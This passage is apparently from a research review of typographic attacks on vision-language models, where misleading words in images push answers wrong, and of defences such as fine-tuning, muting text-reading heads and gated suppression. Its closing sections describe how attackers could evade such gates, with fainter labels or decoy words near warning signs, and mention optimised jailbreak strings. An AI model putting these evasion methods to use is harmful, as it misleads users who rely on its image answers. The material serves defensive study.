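The researchers started from TextVQA, a set of photographs with questions about the text in them. The photographs come from a larger collection that also lists the objects in each image, so they could add a question about an object to every scene. Each of the 3,166 validation scenes has 11 versions, some with misleading text added as an attack. Eight ask about objects, either with four options or as an open question, on the clean image and at three levels of attack. The other three ask about text, on the clean image and at two levels of attack.

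For the object questions, the added word is one of the wrong options. At the hardest level, it names something closely related to the real object. For the text questions, a language model wrote a plausible wrong answer, such as "Go" for a sign that reads "Stop". The researchers placed this wrong answer away from the words needed for the correct one, so a person could still answer.

They tested six models without a defence and with each of three remedies. The remedies were Cheng and colleagues' descriptive prompt and two kinds of fine-tuning. One kind used only attacked object questions, which rewards ignoring text. The other used an equal mix of attacked object questions and attacked text questions. The table gives accuracy for two of the models, with the four-option format for object questions.

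| Model and remedy | Object, clean (%) | Object, attacked (%) | Text, clean (%) | Text, attacked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, none | 92.5 | 68.3 | 54.5 | 49.7 |
| With the prompt | 94.6 | 78.7 | 50.5 | 46.2 |
| Trained to ignore text | 96.8 | 97.6 | 15.3 | 12.0 |
| Trained on both | 97.2 | 97.0 | 53.2 | 50.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, none | 96.9 | 65.9 | 84.6 | 78.1 |
| With the prompt | 96.6 | 76.1 | 71.4 | 68.4 |
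| Trained to ignore text | 98.4 | 99.0 | 80.9 | 72.8 |
| Trained on both | 98.0 | 98.5 | 84.3 | 85.3 |

Training on object questions alone nearly eliminated the errors under attack, but it cut LLaVA's reading score by almost three quarters. The reading score of Qwen3-VL-8B, which is not in the table, fell from 84.0% to 68.5%. Training on object questions alone would have looked like an excellent defence in a test with only object questions. Training on both kinds of question gave about the same protection and kept nearly all the reading ability.

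The scores on attacked object questions probably overstate how well the models learned to ignore text. After training, Qwen2.5-VL scored higher on attacked images than on clean ones, even though the scenes and questions were the same. The added word is always a wrong option, so a model could learn to read it and rule it out. That would also explain why Qwen2.5-VL with ignore-text training did best on the hardest attacks, where reading the word would let it rule out the most tempting wrong option. It scored 99.7% on those and 98.5% on the easy ones.

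Unlike four-option questions, open questions give the model no options to eliminate. Training on both kinds raised Qwen2.5-VL's score on open questions under attack from 26.0 to 53.9, compared with 61.5 on clean images. This score includes a penalty for answers that resemble the attack word. The training therefore protected the model, but less than the near-perfect scores on four-option questions suggest.

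The same experiments show that training can raise clean accuracy on one benchmark while seriously damaging other skills. Ignore-text training raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's clean accuracy on RIO-Bench's four-option object questions from 93.5% to 97.6%. On Cheng and colleagues' clean two-option questions, which cover colours, counting, species and other topics, its accuracy fell from 94.9% to 45.6%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

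Waseda and colleagues also tested which parts of the model need training. Updating only the language model worked almost as well as updating the whole system. When they updated only LLaVA-1.5-7B's image encoder, accuracy on attacked object questions rose from 73.7% to 83.8%, but clean reading fell from 49.5% to 41.7%. This makes sense because the encoder processes the image without the question, so its output can't depend on whether the user needs the text. The result for Qwen2.5-VL is less informative because updating its encoder left both reading scores unchanged, which suggests that the training hardly changed how it handled text.

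Muting heads or ablating features in the encoder has the same limitation. An edit to the language model could in principle depend on the question, but Steinberg and Gal projected out text regardless of the question. No one seems to have run RIO-Bench's reading questions on a model with ablated features or muted heads.

### When suppression is worth the cost

Whether to suppress text depends on how often attacks occur and how often users need the model to read. Suppose a defence adds $g$ points of accuracy on attacked images. It costs $c_{\text{read}}$ points on questions that need reading and $c_{\text{other}}$ on the rest, and a share $r$ of questions need reading. If the costs apply to every input, attacked or not, the defence pays only when the share of attacked inputs exceeds

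$$p^*=\frac{r\,c_{\text{read}}+(1-r)\,c_{\text{other}}}{g}.$$

Suppose the defence adds 15 points under attack but loses 17 points on reading questions and 0.5 on others, and a tenth of questions need reading. The average loss is $0.1\times17+0.9\times0.5=2.15$ points, so the break-even share is $2.15/15$, or about 14%. Each number is similar in size to reported results, but those results come from different defences in different models, and no single defence has produced all three. The gain resembles that from muting heads in CLIP, and the reading loss resembles the average drop on OCRBench from removing one feature in PaliGemma 2.

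The result depends heavily on how much users need the model to read text. The table also includes a larger reading loss of 56 points, similar to what Steinberg and Gal measured when they edited layers 17 to 19 of Qwen3-VL-4B.

| Share of questions that need reading | Break-even share of attacks, 17 points of reading lost | Break-even share of attacks, 56 points of reading lost |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6% | 11% |
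| 10% | 14% | 40% |
| 25% | 31% | 96% |

Few ordinary services would face attacks on 14% of their images, so an always-on defence would usually lower overall accuracy. But the calculation treats all errors as equally bad. If an error caused by an attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary one, the break-even share of attacked images falls from 14% to 1.4%. That could justify suppressing text in a content filter, for example, where people have a reason to attack and the system may have little need to read text.

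### What a fair test would report

To make such a calculation for a real defence, one needs all the numbers from the same model at the same setting. Researchers should choose that setting on separate data and report at least:

- object accuracy on attacked images, and how often the model still gives the written word as its answer
- object accuracy on clean images, including questions where the model has to name the object without a list of options
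- reading accuracy on everyday scenes and on documents, with and without misleading text nearby
- accuracy in copying typed text, to tell lost reading from a general loss of copying
- counting, spatial reasoning and general questions, preferably on images without any writing
- the same scores after editing random heads, features or directions that are matched in number and in how active they are

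Results at several strengths would also show whether a weaker edit keeps most of the protection at a lower cost in reading.

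## Suppressing text only on some images

An always-on defence can lower accuracy on all images, most of which contain no attack. Conditional suppression is meant to avoid this by muting text-reading heads only when an image activates them unusually strongly. In CLIP, it removes most of the accuracy loss on ordinary photographs and keeps most of the protection. It helps generative models much less, and it can't distinguish a misleading label from a street sign that the user wants the model to read.

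A rule for when to intervene matters more for attention heads than for features. Ablating an inactive feature changes nothing, but muting a head affects the model even when the image contains no text.

### How the gate works

In their November 2026 paper, Liu and colleagues add a gate to each of the heads they have selected for muting. The gate measures how much the head is about to add to the class token:

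$$\varphi_i(x)=\Bigl\lVert W_i\sum_t a_t v_t\Bigr\rVert .$$

Here $a_t$ is the attention that the class token gives to token $t$ in head $i$, $v_t$ is that token's value vector, and $W_i$ maps the head's output into the residual stream. The researchers first compute the average $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ of this quantity on photographs without added text. They then mute the head on a new image only if

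$$\frac{\varphi_i(x)-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}>\theta .$$

For example, suppose a head's output has an average length of 10 on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of 2, and $\theta$ is 1. The gate mutes the head on any image where the length exceeds 12. Each head has its own gate, so an image can trigger only some of them. The sparse dictionary helps choose the heads beforehand, but the gates don't use it to decide when to mute them.

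The length of the head's output vector indicates how strongly the head is responding, but not what it is responding to. A head that also carries information about logos or patterns could exceed its threshold on an image that contains no text.

The researchers tried seven thresholds between 0.25 and 3 and kept the one that gave the highest accuracy on a set of attacked images. They didn't consider accuracy on clean images, which favours low thresholds. They tuned the gate for five encoders and two ways of selecting heads, and in four of these ten cases the best threshold was 0.25, the lowest. If the output lengths follow a normal distribution, the gate would mute a head on about 40% of ordinary photographs at that threshold, compared with 7% at 1.5. The paper's statement that clean images rarely trigger the gate is therefore doubtful for the lowest thresholds.

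The calibration photographs may also contain some writing. They come from ImageNet, which the paper treats as free of text, but the ImageNet photographs that most activate the text-reading features show watermarks, product labels and book covers. Any writing in the calibration set raises the average and standard deviation, making the gate less sensitive.

### What the gate saves in CLIP

The table gives averages over the same five CLIP encoders as before. The third column is the change in accuracy on clean ImageNet-100 photographs, in percentage points, and the other columns give object accuracy on attacked images.

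| Heads chosen by | Muted | Clean change | RTA-100 (%) | Disentangling (%) | PAINT (%) | Edited ImageNet-100 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity Score | Always | −1.0 | 69.9 | 82.4 | 70.9 | 75.3 |
| Clarity Score | When the gate fires | −0.2 | 67.7 | 76.8 | 68.4 | 74.8 |
| Text Attribution Score | Always | −0.4 | 70.8 | 75.8 | 71.6 | 76.7 |
| Text Attribution Score | When the gate fires | −0.3 | 69.4 | 73.0 | 70.5 | 76.2 |

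On RTA-100, where undefended CLIP scored 55.1%, the gated version with heads chosen by the Clarity Score kept about 85% of the gain. Protection fell most on Disentangling, by 5.6 points.

Most of the improvement comes from ViT-bigG/14, where always muting the Clarity Score heads caused a 3.3-point loss and the gate reduced it to 0.4 points. In the other four encoders, the gate reduced the average loss from 0.5 points to 0.1.

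Always muting the heads chosen by the Text Attribution Score solves most of the problem without a gate, since it lowered ViT-bigG/14's accuracy by only 0.7 points. It also protected better than gating the Clarity Score heads on three of the four attacked sets, including RTA-100 (75.8% against 70.6%). The gate is therefore most useful when someone has to choose heads without text examples and picks some that have other functions.

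On the edited ImageNet-100 photographs, gating the Clarity Score heads in ViT-bigG/14 raised accuracy under attack from 75.2% to 76.9%. This is some direct evidence that leaving some heads active on some attacked images helped the encoder recognise the object.

A simpler way to preserve accuracy on clean photographs would be to mute fewer heads. Liu and colleagues, who chose heads using random directions, reported results for this in their July 2026 paper. In ViT-H/14, muting 15 heads gave 76.3% on RTA-100 and 83.3% on clean photographs. Muting only 4 raised clean accuracy to 83.9%, about the same as with no defence, but lowered RTA-100 accuracy to 66.5%. Gating the Clarity Score heads in the same encoder also gave 83.9% on clean photographs, with 71.7% on RTA-100. The two methods start from different sets of heads, but the gap suggests that gating preserves more RTA-100 accuracy than muting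 fewer heads does.

Whether to use the gate depends on how common attacks are. With Clarity Score heads, its accuracy is about 0.9 points higher than constant muting's on clean images and about 2.2 points lower on attacked ones, judging by RTA-100. The gate is therefore more accurate overall when fewer than about 29% of images are attacks. With heads chosen by the Text Attribution Score, the gain on clean images is so small that this threshold falls to about 8%. These calculations treat every error equally and ignore any loss in the model's ability to read text.

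Liu and colleagues describe the gated version as causing no loss on clean images. This is fair for most encoders, but in the full evaluation two of the ten versions lost 0.4 and 0.5 points, with confidence intervals entirely below zero.

### The same defence in generative models

The researchers also applied the method to the vision encoders of Gemma 3, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5. They trained a new dictionary for each encoder and used it to choose heads. These encoders may have no class token, so muting a head here means setting its output to zero for every token. The gate uses the average length of the head's output over all tokens, calibrated on 500 ImageNet photographs.

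They tested the models on RIO-Bench's four-option object questions. The table averages the easy, medium and hard attacks.

| Model | Attacked, no defence (%) | Attacked, always muted (%) | Attacked, gated (%) | Clean, no defence (%) | Clean, always muted (%) | Clean, gated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 12B | 48.7 | 49.4 | 49.7 | 94.8 | 94.6 | 94.7 |
| Qwen3-VL, 8B | 70.1 | 72.1 | 71.6 | 95.1 | 95.1 | 95.1 |
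| InternVL3.5, 8B | 58.2 | 58.2 | 58.2 | 95.4 | 95.3 | 95.4 |

On Qwen, suppressing text features on every image worked better than using the gate. Constant suppression did not measurably reduce performance on clean images, so the gate had no loss to prevent. On Gemma, the gated version scored slightly higher, but the difference was within the noise. Neither version helped on InternVL.

Even the clear effect is small compared with the accuracy lost to misleading words. Those words lowered Qwen's accuracy by 25 points, and constant muting recovered about 8% of that loss. They lowered Gemma's by 46 points, and the gated version recovered about 2% of that loss. When Waseda and colleagues tested an older Qwen model on the same benchmark, a more descriptive prompt alone raised accuracy by about 10 points.

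The gain on Gemma is also uncertain. An earlier run of always-on muting on the same model produced an average gain of 1.6 points, twice as large as in the table. The researchers tuned the gate on half of the easy images but reported results for all of them, which may inflate the easy score, where Gemma gained most. Their significance tests pool the three attack levels, which reuse the same scenes, so the tests probably overstate the evidence somewhat. This matters less for Qwen, whose gains are larger and similar at every level.

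The researchers also muted an equal number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers of Gemma 3 12B, and the comparison raises a more basic doubt.

| RIO-Bench images | No defence (%) | Selected heads muted (%) | Random heads muted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.8 | 94.6 | 94.3 |
| Easy attack | 50.7 | 51.7 | 51.8 |
| Medium attack | 48.6 | 49.7 | 49.6 |
| Hard attack | 46.7 | 46.9 | 46.0 |

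Random heads did as well as the selected ones on the easy and medium attacks. The selected heads did better only on the hard attacks, by 28 questions out of 3,166, and there they barely improved on no defence. Most of Gemma's gain may therefore come from disturbing late heads in general. But this comparison used only one random set of heads. In the CLIP experiments, different random sets changed accuracy under attack by between −46 and +17 points, so another set could have given a different result on Gemma.

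After the selected heads were muted, Gemma still chose the attack word on 47% of the easy images and 52% of the hard ones. This may be because the language model also receives the patch tokens that cover the word, and these can already represent the word before the late layers that contain the muted heads.

InternVL's result is harder to explain. Liu and colleagues trained the dictionary twice and compared the heads chosen each time. The choices were identical at the shallowest selected layer but overlapped by only 25% at the deepest. The researchers suggest that this encoder has no localised set of text-reading heads. They also call the result consistent with InternVL's greater robustness, but this doesn't fit their own figures, because Qwen was more robust than InternVL before any defence and benefited most. Misleading words lowered InternVL's accuracy from 95% to 58%, so its encoder must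 pass on their content by some route that the selected heads don't control.

### "Substantial gains" in the earlier paper

In the July paper, the same kind of intervention improved question answering about as little as in the later results, though the abstract describes the gains as "substantial". Averaged over the three levels of attack, accuracy rose by 1.0 to 1.6 points on three sizes of Qwen3-VL and by 1.5 to 1.7 points on two sizes of Gemma 3. It rose by 0.2 points on one InternVL3.5 model and did not rise on the other.

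The two papers chose the heads differently. In July, Liu and colleagues scored them with random directions, using the first image patch in place of the class token, which the encoders lacked. The November paper used trained dictionaries. The similar gains suggest that the choice of dictionary doesn't limit the defence in these models.

The July paper compared each model only with its undefended version. The November paper added the random heads, the repeated training runs and the significance tests. The evidence supports the November paper's description, which calls the effect modest and explicitly does not claim that the selected heads are better than others in generative models.

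### Detecting text and detecting an attack

Other researchers have used SAE features to detect attacks directly. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) flags images that activate many attack-related features. *Detect and Suppress* (Horiba, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) turns down one feature in robot-control models when a classifier detects an adversarial patch. Neither paper tested misleading words.

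Those attacks use pixel patterns optimised to mislead a model. Such patterns have no ordinary use, so there is good reason to suppress any that a system detects. But most writing is harmless, and much of it is useful. A feature for the word "taxi" could fire in the same way on a note stuck to a clock and on the roof sign of a real taxi, so its activation doesn't show whether someone wrote the word to deceive.

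Whether to suppress text also depends on the user's question, which a gate in the image encoder never receives. For an image of a clock with a note reading "taxi", the gate makes the same choice whether the user asks about the clock or the note.

This limits how much the gate can help. It can avoid the loss in performance on images without writing, but it is likely to fire on the images that the user wants the model to read. In the earlier break-even example, a perfect text detector would remove the 0.5-point loss on other tasks but leave the 17-point loss on reading. If a tenth of questions required reading, the break-even share of attacks would fall only from 14% to about 11%.

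A gate might barely lower accuracy on ImageNet, where few photographs are dominated by text, yet still fire on most photographs of shops, packaging or road signs. A useful test would measure how often the gate fires on such images when there is no attack, and how well the model reads text when it does.

One possible remedy in a generative model is to mute the text-reading heads unless the user asks about text in the image. The reading features that Batra and colleagues found in PaliGemma 2 would be a poor trigger for muting, because they tend to activate when the user needs the model to read.

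Some cases would remain ambiguous even with access to the question. If a user shows the model a white bottle and asks what is in it, the label may be the only evidence. An accurate label and a false one would produce the same kind of activation, and suppressing both would leave the model to guess. Telling them apart would require other evidence, such as a mismatch between the label and the shape of the bottle or the colour of its contents.

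### Encoders that take an instruction

Another approach is to tell the image encoder what to look for. Mao, Lin and Chu (2026), in *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception*, built an encoder called LIVE that receives a written instruction along with the image. Its output is

$$z = E(x,\,T(q)),$$

where $x$ is the image, $q$ is the instruction, $T$ is a text encoder and $E$ is the image encoder. A linear layer turns the encoded instruction into extra tokens, which enter the vision transformer beside the patch tokens. Attention can then combine the two from the first layer on.

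The researchers started from SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP. They had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash write questions and answers about ImageNet photographs, which gave about 16.4 million combinations of image, question and answer. They kept the text encoder fixed and trained the image encoder so that its output for an image and a question was close to the text encoder's vector for the answer.

One of their illustrations shows an apple labelled "iPod". Attention from the instruction falls on the label when the instruction is to read the text, and on the apple when it is to identify the fruit. A gate based only on the image cannot produce this behaviour.

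In tests, LIVE protected only slightly against misleading text. On ImageNet photographs with a sticker in the middle showing the wrong class name, an ordinary SigLIP 2 encoder named the object in 48.3% of cases. LIVE, with the instruction "Ignoring text, what is the object?", named it in 51.5%. The gain was much larger in a separate test of reading words printed on ImageNet photographs, where accuracy rose from 10.5% to 39.0%, although the instructed encoder still misread most of the words.

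These two results don't prove that the instruction switched the encoder between the object and the word. The scores add up to about 90%, so if both tests used the same photographs, an encoder that ignored the instruction could have reached both by matching the object in some images and the word in others. A clearer test would give LIVE both instructions on each image and count how often it answered both correctly.

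Other results make it likely that instructions do have a strong effect. In one version of LIVE, adding the instruction "Classify the main object" raised accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, with no attack, from 49.3% to 68.2%. Mao and colleagues found this wording by having Gemini generate and refine candidates, but they didn't report how it performs on attacked images. It might do better than "Ignoring text", since they warn that the text encoder may handle negation poorly.

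LIVE also requires far more computation than a gate. It involved retraining the whole image encoder on 256 specialised processors, whereas Liu and colleagues' gate leaves the model's weights unchanged and needs only a small calculation for each selected head. The two ideas could be combined by using an instruction to set each gate's threshold, raising it when the user wants the model to read and lowering it when the user asks about an object.

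### Attackers who adapt

All these results come from attacks that weren't designed to evade the defence. An attacker who knows about a gate can evade it by keeping the head's output below the threshold. In the example with a limit of 12, a bold label that pushes a head's output to 15 would trigger the gate, but a fainter one that pushes it to 11.5 would not. The fainter label has less effect on the model, but the attack may still work if the model is already unsure about the object, or if several heads each carry a little information about the word.

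Some ordinary attacks already seem to get past the gate in this way. With Clarity Score heads, gating lowered accuracy by 5.6 points on Disentangling, whose photographs show plain sticky notes not designed to avoid detection. An attacker who varied the size and contrast of the writing would probably find more attacks that get through.

An attacker could also exploit the gate by adding harmless words near a warning sign. If writing anywhere in an image makes the encoder stop reading, the model would then miss the warning. An always-on defence has the same weakness on every image, but a gate lets the attacker choose when the model cannot read.

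The defence might also fail on unfamiliar lettering, because the researchers selected the heads using text printed along the edges of photographs. Changing the wording or font probably won't get around it, since even scrambled glyphs produced a similar ranking of heads. Muting also worked well on the handwritten notes in Disentangling and PAINT, so handwriting is less of a gap than Liu and colleagues suggest by listing it as a possible way around their defence. Strong distortion, very low contrast and attacks aimed at the heads left active remain untested.

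Resizing an image can change which words a model reads, as İncidelen and colleagues found with layered sharp and soft lettering. When they shrank the images to 64 by 64 pixels, the six models that had read almost only the sharp letters at full resolution read the soft text exactly in 94% to 100% of images and the sharp text in none. A detector that examined the full-size image could therefore find different words from those a model read in a reduced copy. This is only a possible weakness, because the researchers didn't test any defence.

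Attackers might also target the SAE itself. Evidence on whether SAEs resist this is mixed and comes mainly from language models. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026) replaced the activations at one layer of a language model with an SAE's reconstruction, then attacked the model by adding an optimised string of text to harmful requests. The median success rate across six models fell from 55% to 19%, even though the attack could optimise its string through the SAE.

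Sparser reconstructions gave more protection. Of the strings optimised against undefended models, 0.9% succeeded on Gemma 2 9B when its SAE used about 11 active features, and 21.2% succeeded when it used about 310. This is likely because these strings depend on fine details of the activations, which a very sparse reconstruction discards. A note reading "taxi" instead works through a meaning that the model has learned to represent well, so a reconstruction would probably preserve that meaning.

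A defence that ablates text-reading features also depends on those features firing during an attack. Saiyed and colleagues cite work by Li and colleagues that manipulated SAE features with small changes to the input. If the same is possible in a vision encoder, an attacker could try to keep the text-reading features inactive while the word still influenced the answer through other features or the reconstruction error. An attacker who uploads a digital image can adjust every pixel, which gives much more control over such details than writing a word by hand.

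A fair test would let the attacker make repeated attempts against the complete system, including its gate and any image resizing, and the same number against the undefended model, then compare the success rates. If trying a few dozen changes of wording, size or position made the two rates about equal, the defense would give little protection against a determined attacker, even if it worked well on fixed photographs.
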